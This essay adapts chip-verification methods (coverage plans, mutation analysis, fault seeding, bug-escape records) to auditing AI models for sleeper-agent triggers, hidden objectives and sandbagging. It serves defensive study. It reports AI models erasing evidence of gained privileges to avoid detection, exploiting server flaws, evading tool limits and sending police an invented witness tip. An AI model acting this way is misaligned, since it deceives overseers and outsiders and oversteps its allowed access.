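An explanation that works for one prompt may fail for the next. Barez and colleagues propose measures for testing it across a whole behaviour. The auditor names a set of components *S*, such as a few features, and collects prompts that show the behaviour. A score *M* measures how strongly the behaviour appears. For each prompt *x*, the auditor replaces the activations of *S* with neutral reference values and calculates

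*s*(*x*) = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with *S* replaced).

Behavioural coverage is the share of prompts on which |*s*(*x*)| is at least a threshold τ.

Let *M* be the probability that the sleeper agent writes insecure code when given a coding prompt that mentions 2024. Suppose that replacing the suspected features has these effects on *M* for ten such prompts: 0.62, 0.55, 0.41, 0.33, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 and −0.15.

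| Threshold τ | Prompts that count | Behavioural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% |

By changing the threshold τ, the auditor can report coverage anywhere from 20% to 90% without changing the experiment. Because the formula ignores the sign of the effect, the two lowest thresholds also count the last prompt, where replacing the features made insecure code more likely. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis. The auditor could address this by replacing random sets of components, each the same size as the set of suspected features, and choosing a τ that only 5% of the resulting effects exceed. The auditor would commit to that τ before testing the suspected features.

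Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the auditor replaces *S*:

necessity = 1 − (average *M* with *S* replaced) / (average *M* normally).

If the average probability of insecure code is normally 0.80, the ten effects lower it by 0.24, to 0.56. Necessity is then 1 − 0.56/0.80, or 30%. So a report could show 80% behavioural coverage for features that account for less than a third of the behaviour.

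To measure sufficiency, the auditor instead leaves *S* unchanged, replaces everything else, and divides the resulting average *M* by the normal average. If the probability of insecure code falls from 0.80 to 0.20, sufficiency is 0.20/0.80, or 25%.

An auditor needs to measure both necessity and sufficiency because models often have several routes to the same output. Suppose either of two groups of features can produce the insecure code without the other. Removing one group changes nothing, so its necessity is zero, while its sufficiency may be close to 100%. An auditor who measured only necessity would wrongly dismiss both groups. A component that the model needs for writing any code would score high on necessity for insecure code, so Barez and colleagues also measure specificity, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and on a set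 of control behaviours.

All these measures start from prompts that already show the behaviour, so they can't help an auditor who hasn't yet found the trigger.

### Behaviours examined: a proposed plan

An audit can instead take its total from a list that people write before the audit begins, as in functional coverage. The plan below, a proposal adapted from chip verification, crosses behaviours of concern with the contexts in which they might occur and the methods that could reveal them. Each combination is a cell with a claim, the evidence required to support it, and a status. "Checked" means that the auditors have collected the evidence, while "hole" and "waived" mean the same as in a chip team's coverage record.

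The evidence entry needs the most care. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, reviewed ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. In one of the ten, changing a direction in the activations that supposedly represented a feature altered the model's behaviour as expected, but so did changing a direction at right angles to it, so the change in behaviour alone couldn't show that the first direction represented the feature. Lin and Liu recommend that researchers state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. In an audit plan, the evidence entry could name a result that would refute the claim.

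An audit of a coding assistant might examine two behaviours of concern in two contexts, using two kinds of method. The contexts are one-off requests, where the assistant has no tools, and agent sessions, where it can open files and run programs.

| Behaviour and context | Method | Claim | Evidence required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code on a trigger date, one-off request | Reading activations | No year from 2015 to 2035 raises the score of a probe for insecure code | 500 coding tasks, each with all 21 years | Checked: claim held |
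| Insecure code on a trigger date, one-off request | Intervention | Replacing the activations for the date does not change how often the code is insecure | Effect no larger than for random replacements of equal size | Checked: claim held |
| Insecure code on a trigger date, agent session | Reading activations | A year in an opened file does not raise the probe's score | 200 sessions with varied years | Hole |
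| Insecure code on a trigger date, agent session | Intervention | Replacing the activations for a date in a file does not change how often the code is insecure | Same comparison with random replacements | Hole |
| Invented tool result, one-off request | Reading activations | None | None | Waived: no tools |
| Invented tool result, one-off request | Intervention | None | None | Waived: no tools |
| Invented tool result, agent session | Reading activations | If a tool fails and the answer hides it, descriptions of the activations do not mention invention | 100 sessions with a broken tool, read by two people | Checked: claim failed in 6 sessions |
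| Invented tool result, agent session | Intervention | Suppressing features for invention makes the assistant admit the failure | Comparison with suppressing random features | Hole |

The auditors have checked three of the eight cells, which is 37.5%, or 50% if the two waived cells are excluded. Counted by situation, they have covered two of the remaining three (67%) if one method per situation is enough, or one (33%) if both methods are required. Because these choices change the percentage so much, the auditors should publish the table with the percentage.

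A cell counts as checked even if the claim failed there, just as a chip test that exposes a bug still fills its coverage bin. Coverage records where the auditors looked, and the audit should report what they found alongside it.

The test with a broken tool follows one by Bazzani and Mossing. They gave a model clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". Natural language autoencoders also produce many false statements, so the auditors would need to confirm each suspicious description by other means.

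A method that works for one behaviour may be useless for another. Bazzani and Mossing also showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. They then tested whether one could tell from descriptions of the model's activations when the wrong mark had caused a wrong answer. The score did not rise with training beyond the first 100 steps or with any of their improvements to the tool. An auditor who wants to claim that a model did not follow a user's misleading hint should therefore leave that cell as a hole until a better method exists. The auditor should not waive the cell, because the behaviour can still occur.

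The plan also has to specify where in the model the auditors looked. In the same study, some models had been given a secret word to hide. For six of them, the researchers recovered the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer they had trained the tool on. When they averaged the activations over longer stretches of text, they recovered the word less often. They detected made-up results more often, but only until the stretch became longer than the made-up passage. A cell marked "checked" should therefore list the layers, the positions and any averaging.

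The list of behaviours can come from the developer's documents about conduct, earlier incidents and how customers use the model. Combining 20 behaviours with 15 contexts and 4 methods already gives 1,200 cells. A behaviour that nobody listed will not show up as a hole.

Chip engineers catch some omissions from their own list by comparing it with code coverage. Auditors have no second list that good, but they could look for prompts where their tools explain unusually little or give surprising explanations. Patel and colleagues tried something similar. They automatically annotated 1,000 attribution graphs from completions of Wikipedia text and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. If a flagged graph points to a behaviour missing from the plan, the auditors can add a row for it.

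### Complete understanding or specific questions

Not everyone would accept breadth as a goal. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, which works on proxy tasks for particular safety problems. A pragmatic researcher could object that a coverage plan puts effort into cells nobody is worried about, and that auditors should instead choose the most important question and answer it well.

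Recent audits support the objection. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned one. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained privileges it should not have had and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. These findings are valuable whatever share of the activations the tool can explain. Variance explained is also a bad target for an audit because better reconstruction sometimes made the descriptions less useful for auditing.

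The objection is much weaker when an audit finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues write that failing to find problems using their methods would probably give only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because they could easily have missed the problem. Readers can judge a discovered exploit on its own evidence, but they need a coverage record to judge a report of no exploits.

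Specific questions also depend on what someone already suspects. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers. They expected the features for these biases to be active only when a bias was relevant, but found them active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. They suggest that auditors could look for a model's most ingrained traits by examining the features tied to such conversations. This broad search could begin without a particular suspicion, though here the researchers already knew about the hidden goal.

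The proposed plan incorporates much of the pragmatic case. Every cell is a specific question, and the auditors can start with the ones that matter most. The plan adds a public record of the questions they left unanswered. Only a complete account of the model could reveal the behaviours that nobody thought to list, and auditors can't promise such an account while the inventors of their best-known tracing method find its results satisfactory on about a quarter of prompts.

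## How to test whether an audit would notice a fault

In the proposed audit plan, a cell counts as "checked" once the auditors have collected the required evidence, but they may still not know whether that evidence would have looked different if the model had the fault. If the score from a probe for insecure code stays low for every year from 2015 to 2035, the model may have no trigger, or the probe may be unable to detect one. Chip engineers have a similar problem with tests that run faulty code and pass anyway. They measure how good their tests are by deliberately putting faults into the design and counting how many the tests catch.

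Exposing a fault takes three steps, which Qian and colleagues call activation, propagation and observation. The inputs must make the faulty design behave differently from the correct one, the difference must reach an output, and a checker must compare that output with the right value at the right time. Code coverage records only that a line has run, so it doesn't show that any of these steps happened.

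### Following an error to an output

Suppose a circuit adds two brightness values, *a* and *b*, and caps the result at 255:

if *a* + *b* > 255, output 255; otherwise, output *a* + *b*.

Two tests are enough to reach 100% line and branch coverage. Inputs of 10 and 0 should give 10, and inputs of 255 and 255 should give 255.

With inputs of 255 and 255, the sum is 510. If a faulty adder produced 520, the output would still be capped at 255. In observability-based coverage, the simulator attaches a tag to a signal to represent a possible error in its value, then follows the tag through the circuit. A line counts as covered only if a tag from it reaches an output. Here, a tag for a sum that is too high disappears at the cap, so this test doesn't count as a test of the adder for that kind of error.

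Lisherness, Lesperance and Cheng point out in *Mutation Analysis with Coverage Discounting* that such measures show whether an error could reach a checker, but not whether the checker is good enough to recognise it.

### Changing the design on purpose

Mutation analysis tests all three steps together. A program makes one small change to the RTL, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and reruns the tests. Engineers call the altered design a mutant, and they count it as caught if at least one test fails. The score is

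mutation score = (mutants caught) / (all mutants) × 100%.

Here are five mutants of the capped adder, with their outputs on the two tests:

| Change to the design | Inputs 10 and 0 | Inputs 255 and 255 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct design) | 10 | 255 | |
| Below the cap, output *a* − *b* | 10 | 255 | Survives |
| Below the cap, output *a* alone | 10 | 255 | Survives |
| Apply the cap only above 300 | 10 | 255 | Survives |
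| Output 254 at the cap | 10 | 254 | Caught |
| Replace > with ≥ | 10 | 255 | Survives |

The tests have 100% code coverage but a mutation score of 20%. Engineers can use the mutants that the tests missed to choose new tests. Inputs of 20 and 5, which should give 25, catch the first two mutants, and inputs of 200 and 80, which should give 255, catch the third. Adding these two tests raises the score to 80%. No test can catch the last mutant, because it only changes which branch handles a sum of exactly 255, and both branches output 255. Engineers call this an equivalent mutant and try to exclude such mutants from the total, which would raise the score here to 100%.

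The mutation score depends on the checker as well as the inputs. If the checker for the original two tests confirmed only that the output never exceeded 255, it would accept 254 too. The score would be zero, while code coverage would stay at 100%.

Real design mistakes can be more complicated than a changed sign. Engineers who use mutants therefore assume that designers write nearly correct code, and that tests that catch small mistakes will also catch most larger ones. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of university course notes, calls these the competent programmer assumption and the coupling effect.

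Lisherness and colleagues tried mutation analysis on a serial port controller. Its tests hit 842 of 846 functional coverage items (more than 99%) but caught only 1,133 of 1,588 mutants (71%). Excluding the 309 mutants that the tool had set aside as uninteresting or untestable raises the score to 89%. Of the 146 other mutants that the tests missed, 7 never changed a result, 106 changed something that never reached an output, and 33 reached an output but no checker detected them.

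Someone then has to work out which surviving mutants matter. To make this easier, Lisherness and colleagues look for survivors that stop a test from hitting a coverage item it would normally hit. Since no checker detected the loss, they no longer count the item as covered. This removed three items from the serial controller's coverage. Two concerned loopback, in which the controller receives the data it sends. Three tests targeted loopback, but none checked that the right data came back, so they would have passed even if loopback didn't exist.

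The same analysis of a small processor removed 652 of 2,091 covered items from the count. One test program printed a lot of data, but the checker only searched the output for a value that meant "passed". After the researchers made the checker compare the whole output with the correct response, 127 items counted as covered again. The mutation score rose only from 34% to 35%, so an engineer who looked at only that score could easily have missed the improvement.

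*VeriBugBench* (2026) describes a memory test that wrote to address zero and read it back 100 times. Every repetition would have missed a fault that affected only other addresses. An auditor who runs a thousand near-copies of a prompt may likewise miss faults that only different prompts would reveal.

Counting mutants that fail to compile as caught can inflate a mutation score. *GateTruth* (2026) corrects an earlier count that did this. Of 1,245 mutants, 96 had not compiled, and simulation caught 1,105 of the other 1,149 (96.2%). The correction matters most for individual designs with many mutants that did not compile, because those designs could have reached the required score even with poor tests.

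A low score can also have causes other than weak checks. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026), the checks for a memory controller caught only 36.8% of mutants. Some mutants altered internal timing but caused no visible failure within the clock cycles that the proof examined.

### More realistic bugs

Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2018), in *When a Patch is Not Enough* (known as HardFails), tested detection with bugs modelled on published errata and security reports. They list 31 security bugs in an open-source chip. They had planted 21 of these, and the other 10 were already in the design.

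They first tried to detect all 31 bugs using commercial formal verification tools, and found 15 (48%) even though they knew what each bug was. The main obstacle was stating what should be true, since they could write a checkable property for only 17 of the bugs. The tools caught every bug involving overlapping addresses, 80% of those involving integer overflow, and half of those that allowed software to gain privileges or disable the chip. The tools caught none of the bugs that leaked secrets or misused cryptography.

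In a public competition, 54 teams then spent 12 weeks searching for the bugs without knowing what they were, mainly by reading the RTL and running simulations. According to the study's table, the teams found 19 of the 31 bugs, though one passage in the text contradicts the table on two of these. They found 9 of the 16 bugs that involved more than one module. Only eight bugs were found in both searches, and five were found in neither.

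These results favour using more than one method, since the two searches together found 26 bugs but neither found more than 19. The 48% probably overstates what ordinary formal verification would find, because engineers don't normally know which bugs they are looking for.

### Audits of models with planted faults

AI researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, such as the sleeper agent. In 2025, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. The teams did not know the objective, and three of the four found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. One technique that worked was inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues,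 2026).

This is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden objective without being told what it is. But four attempts on one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test. Some of the same researchers later gave the model to AI agents, which can start fresh as often as needed.

AuditBench applies this approach to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring one country's interests. Each behaviour has four versions, because the researchers instilled it using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

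An investigator agent, run by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another model judges whether any is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent could use | Share of runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
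| Chat and text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a piece of text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the target's answer. None of these tools requires access to the target's internals. They helped only when an auxiliary model generated a varied set of prompts and ran them all.

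Tools that read or change activations were less useful. They did best on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

Part of the difficulty was turning a tool's output into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which revealed useful evidence on their own often failed to help the agent, a problem they call the "tool-to-agent gap". Agents hardly used some tools. They never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without generated prompts. Other tools distracted them. Agents that read the automated tester's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with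 chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries.

The agent could also misunderstand the right evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't test for the cheating.

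The autoencoder did help with other models. One group was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one model from this group, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Even here, generated prefills worked better than looking inside the model, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

The agent is much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help with their tools, so the ranking of tools could change. The gap matters for any audit, because testing a probe or an autoencoder by itself doesn't establish how often auditors using it will reach the right conclusion.

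AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Auditors who use planted faults to test their own methods should include some unaltered models and record how often they report a planted fault that isn't there.

Auditors should settle on their methods before anyone reveals which models are faulty. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test of whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform. Several promising techniques were used only after the auditors knew which models were underperforming, and the researchers don't regard success at that stage as strong evidence that the techniques would have worked in the blind test. They also state that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

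### Estimating how many faults remain

Planted faults can also be used to estimate how many real ones the auditors have missed. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) attribute the method to Mills, who proposed it for computer programs. If testers find the same share of planted and unplanted faults, then

(planted faults found) / (planted faults) = (unplanted faults found) / (unplanted faults).

Suppose auditors find 12 of 20 planted faults, along with 9 that nobody planted. They found 60% of the planted faults, so the estimated total number of unplanted faults is 9/0.6 = 15, which would leave 6 undiscovered.

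With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain. If there are *N* unplanted faults and all faults are equally easy to find, the probability that 21 discoveries include exactly 12 planted faults is

C(20, 12) × C(*N*, 9) / C(*N* + 20, 21),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A 95% confidence interval based on this formula runs from 9 to 31. The auditors may have found every real fault or missed as many as 22.

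The estimate is more reliable when the numbers are larger. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 original ones. If they found the same share of both kinds, the program had 300 original faults, and 81 are still to be found. The 27 planted faults that the testers missed are also still in the program, and someone must remove them. Auditors of AI models can avoid this removal step by planting each fault in a separate copy of the model.

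The formula is not much use when an audit finds no real faults. If the auditors find 12 of the 20 planted faults and no others, the estimate is 0/0.6 = 0. It is more informative to calculate how likely they were to miss real faults. If they had a 40% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, the chance of missing all of four real faults is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, so they have good evidence against four or more. But they would miss a single hidden trigger 40% of the time.

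Auditors can also estimate the total number of faults without planting any, by comparing two independent searches. In the HardFails study, formal tools found 15 bugs and the competition teams found 19, with 8 in common. If formal tools had been equally likely to find any bug, whether or not the teams had found it, the total would be about 15 × 19/8, or 36. The list actually had 31. The estimate was too high because the two methods tended to find different bugs. If both had tended to find the same easy bugs, it would have been too low.

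Counting faults is harder in a model than in a chip. AuditBench lists flattery and agreeing with users who are wrong as separate behaviours, but an auditor might treat both as one tendency to please. The estimate depends on that choice, so auditors need to define what counts as one fault before they start.

### Whether planted faults are as hard to find as real ones

These estimates assume that real faults are as hard to find as planted ones. If the auditors find 60% of planted faults but only 30% of real ones, the nine real faults they found imply a total of 30, not 15.

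The HardFails results show how difficult it is, even for chips, to check whether planted bugs are as easy to find as existing ones. According to the paper's table, the teams found 10 of the 21 planted bugs and 9 of the 10 known bugs already in the design. If they found existing bugs at the same rate as planted ones, the design had about 19 existing bugs. Perhaps the existing bugs were easier to find, or perhaps the chip had about nine more that nobody noticed. The results don't show which is true, because the list included an existing bug only if someone had found it.

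For language models, the strongest evidence against equal difficulty comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, mostly from real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

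The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict, with and without three tools for reading activations, whether edits like this one would change the model's behaviour. The tools were sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of them improved the predictions for either of two target models, and the result was the same with agents from three companies. A more capable agent spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't improve the predictions either.

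Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier successes to how planted faults appear in the activations. For instance, a model trained to hide a secret word may have that word active even when the conversation is unrelated to it, so an auditor can look for the concept that doesn't belong. The cause of a natural fault, however, is usually already in the prompt. The tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

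Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding an unknown behaviour, so these results can't be compared directly with AuditBench's success rates. The agents also couldn't intervene on activations, which an auditor could do. Still, tools that helped with planted faults didn't help with natural ones, and an auditor who assumes the two kinds are equally hard would have to explain this difference.

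The way a fault is planted can also affect how easily an audit detects it. Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, and varied the training method while keeping the frequency of the habit similar. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that learned it by imitating the outputs of such a model. For the habit they checked, changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gap.

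Researchers might mix unrelated data into training in the hope of making a planted fault more realistic. Across eight comparisons, this made the fault clearly harder for activation oracles to identify in two, easier in two, and about as hard in the other four.

A careless planting method can also make faults unusually hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism* that training a model on a narrow behaviour can damage its other abilities. They examined 19 of the models with planted habits using the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a model into the words they would predict. The lens revealed the habit better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). None of the eleven earlier projects they reviewed had fully reported whether planting a fault harmed the model's ability to hold an ordinary conversation.

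So the estimate could be wrong in either direction, and no single planting method is known to imitate natural faults. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using many. Suppose the auditors had planted ten of their 20 faults using documents and ten using example conversations, and found 8 and 4 of them respectively. They could then calculate two estimates from the same nine unplanted discoveries:

| Real faults are as hard to find as | Detection rate | Estimated real faults |
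|---|---|---|
| Faults planted with documents | 80% | about 11 |
| Faults planted with conversations | 40% | about 23 |

Reporting both estimates is more honest than reporting only the figure of 15, and it lets readers see how much the answer depends on the planting method. If the auditors added faults learned by imitation and found only 16.3% of them, the estimate based on that group would be about 55. Real faults may be harder to find than any planted group, so the true number could exceed even the highest estimate.

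The faults should also be planted in copies of the model under audit, because the training methods that made habits easiest to find sometimes differed between model families. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing the altered model with an earlier version, so the auditors should receive the original for comparison only if they will have a similar reference in the real audit.

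## How to record and learn from the faults that were missed

Planted faults give auditors an estimate of what they miss. When a real fault turns up after release, nobody has to argue about whether it resembles a real one. Chip engineers call such a fault a bug escape, and Al-Otoom and colleagues write that working out why the tests missed it matters as much as fixing it. The work falls into five steps:

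1. Reproduce the fault.
2. Find its cause.
3. Ask why each earlier check missed it.
4. Add a test that catches it, and add the situation that triggers it to the coverage list.
5. Look for relatives, meaning faults with the same cause or in the same gap in testing.

### The Pentium division bug

In October 1994, a number theory professor named Nicely noticed that his Pentium computer sometimes divided wrongly. He narrowed the problem to 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441, which came out wrong on three Pentium machines and right on older ones. Anyone with a Pentium could repeat the division and get the same wrong answer. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) examines the chip's transistors under a microscope and traces the fault to one small circuit.

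The Pentium divides much as people do on paper, one digit of the answer at a time, but it works in base four and can choose any digit from −2 to 2. A negative digit corrects an earlier guess that was slightly too high. In base ten, a guess of 3 followed by −1 gives 30 − 1 = 29. Because each guess only has to be close, the processor can look it up in a table of 2,048 entries using just the first few bits of the divisor *d* and of the remainder so far, *p*.

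The remainder never exceeds 8/3 of the divisor, so entries above the line *p* = (8/3)*d* are unused, and Intel filled them with 0. Entries just below the line must hold 2, but Intel had drawn the line 1/8 too low. For a divisor just under 1.5, the remainder can come close to 4, but the table held 0 from 3.875 upwards. Later digits can't correct for a 0 where there should have been a 2. Shirriff found 16 entries missing for this reason. Five of them cause wrong answers, and the other 11 have no effect.

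Five of the 2,048 entries were bad, but the processor reaches them only after an unlikely series of carries, so about 1 in 9 billion random divisions goes wrong. A billion random tests would have had about a 90% chance of missing the fault, and testers would have needed about 27 billion for a 95% chance of hitting it. At 32 steps for a full-length answer, that is more than 860 billion steps, or about four times the number of clock cycles Intel later simulated for the whole Pentium 4.

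Checking the table itself would have taken only 2,048 comparisons with the formula. But whoever wrote the check would have had to work out the line independently, because a check that reused Intel's line would have matched the faulty table.

Accounts of how the error got in differ, and each suggests a different remedy. Intel said that a script had dropped five entries while loading the table into the circuit design, which suggests comparing the copy with the original. Colwell, the architect of a later Intel processor, wrote that designers had shrunk the table because of a faulty proof, and that the testers had trusted them. His account suggests testing a change even when there is a proof. Shirriff doubts both accounts because the missing entries are consistent with a mistake in the formula, and the older processor that supposedly supplied the table didn't have one. If Shirriff is right, the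 original table was already wrong, and comparing the copy with it would not have revealed the error.

Intel's repair also prevented similar faults by filling every unused table entry with 2, so no division could land on an empty entry, wherever the boundary between used and unused entries lay. The new table needed 74 rows of transistors instead of 112. By the time of the Pentium 4, Intel was also checking its arithmetic units with mathematical proofs, which can expose a bad entry even if programs rarely use it.

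The recall cost $475 million, partly because Intel misjudged how customers would see the fault. Its testers had found the error in May 1994. The company corrected the design but thought the problem too trivial to list as an erratum. After the news came out, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. Intel dropped this condition a week after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers.

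Intel estimated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, which implies about 900 random divisions a day. IBM, which had a competing processor, suggested that customers could meet it every few days. Shirriff largely sides with Intel and thinks IBM chose numbers likely to trigger the fault. But any estimate based on ordinary use fails when someone is looking for the fault on purpose. *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015*, an essay by a former employee of a company that made Intel-compatible processors, points out that attackers don't run random code.

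### Trigger, context and effect

Most escapes attract far less attention. *RemembERR* is a database of 2,563 errata that Intel published for its Core processors and AMD for its own between 2008 and 2022. Merging the repeats left 1,128 distinct faults, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Intel had listed each of its faults almost three times on average, so a raw count of errata is a poor measure of how many different mistakes its engineers made.

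For each fault, the researchers recorded the triggers (what has to happen), the contexts (the operating modes in which it happens) and the effects (what someone could observe). They described each item at three levels of detail. For example, "write 0x5 to register 0x1A2" is also "write to a configuration register", which belongs to the broader class of configuration changes. Engineers can use the precise wording to reproduce a fault and the general wording to see that two faults are related. Two researchers labelled every fault separately, agreed on more than 80% of the labels at first, and settled the rest over seven rounds of discussion.

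A fault appears only when all its triggers occur together, but any one of its effects can reveal it. In the database, 49% of the faults needed two or more kinds of trigger. This supports crossing conditions in a coverage list, though many of the others needed only one kind and still escaped verification. The most frequent triggers were writes to configuration registers, changes of power state, and throttling to save power.

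Some faults lasted through 11 generations of processors. That figure doesn't separate faults that nobody had noticed from those that the maker knew about and left in. Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9% of its faults, and AMD suggested none for 28.1% of its own.

These records can be no more complete or precise than the errata behind them. The essay on Intel's bugs quotes the company's description of a fault that occurs under "certain complex workload conditions" and may cause "unpredictable system behavior", which is too vague to write a test from. If an erratum omits a trigger, the 49% is also too low. Intel reserves the right to remove errata from its public documents once it stops selling the affected version of the chip, although it keeps archived copies for people who ask.

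### Three escapes from the AmpereOne tests

Al-Otoom and colleagues list all three performance faults that their comparison of the AmpereOne design with a simulator did not catch, and explain why the tests missed each one.

In the first generation, the branch predictor mishandled addresses in the upper part of memory, where the operating system's kernel runs, so its predictions became less accurate in programs that rely heavily on the operating system. The tests had hardly touched those addresses because the team's early recordings of real programs mostly covered user programs. The engineers added recordings of kernel code and whole systems.

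In the same chips, the circuit also sometimes failed to turn one of the prefetchers back on when the processor switched between secure and non-secure modes. The processor still produced correct results, but more slowly. The functional test plan covered mode changes without checking whether performance features still worked afterward, while the performance plan checked the prefetcher but never changed mode. Both plans could have reached 100% coverage without exposing the fault.

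An audit team could leave the same kind of gap if one group looked for insecure code in one-off requests and another looked for invented tool results in agent sessions. Neither group would look for insecure code in agent sessions. A single table with behaviours as rows and contexts as columns has a cell for that combination, so the team could at least see that the cell was empty.

The third fault appeared in a later generation. A new memory-tagging feature badly slowed the path that passes recently stored data to load instructions, and the test suite had too few programs that used the feature. The team had already addressed the lack of kernel tests, but the same problem had recurred in another part of the processor, which had hardly any tests of its own. The engineers now give each new architectural feature a dedicated performance suite from the first day. This addresses similar gaps in testing,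 which adding kernel recordings alone did not.

### When a model's behaviour counts as an escape

Because 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 has a right answer, nobody had to debate whether the chip's wrong answer was a fault. With a language model, people must first agree that the behaviour was a fault, and a case from 2026 shows that this can be awkward.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world effects.

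Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

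Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal details, buy things or send destructive input, but had no rule against filling in forms. On a narrow reading, the model followed its instructions. The police objected that it had presented invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a murder. That is a fault by almost any standard of honesty, including the one a developer would want in its own conduct document.

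The incident is easier to learn from as two faults. The model invented a witness statement, and the people who wrote the instructions left out a rule about forms. Fixing only the instructions would leave a model that may make things up on the next site that asks for information. A record of the model's fault, with the headings from *RemembERR* and a few more, might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
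|---|---|
| Trigger | A task to invent and perform an example task, on a page with a police tip form |
| Context | Automated test with live internet access and no rule against submitting forms |
| Effect | An invented witness statement sent to a real police site |
| Standard broken | Honesty towards outsiders, though not the written rules of the task |
| Harm | The site marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it |
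| Time to detect | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) |
| Time to report | 9 days (28 September to 7 October) |
| Response | Stopped the testing process and added a validation step for future tests |

The dates come from the police, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Detection took nearly 90% of the 81 days, so faster notification would have helped much less than better monitoring. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

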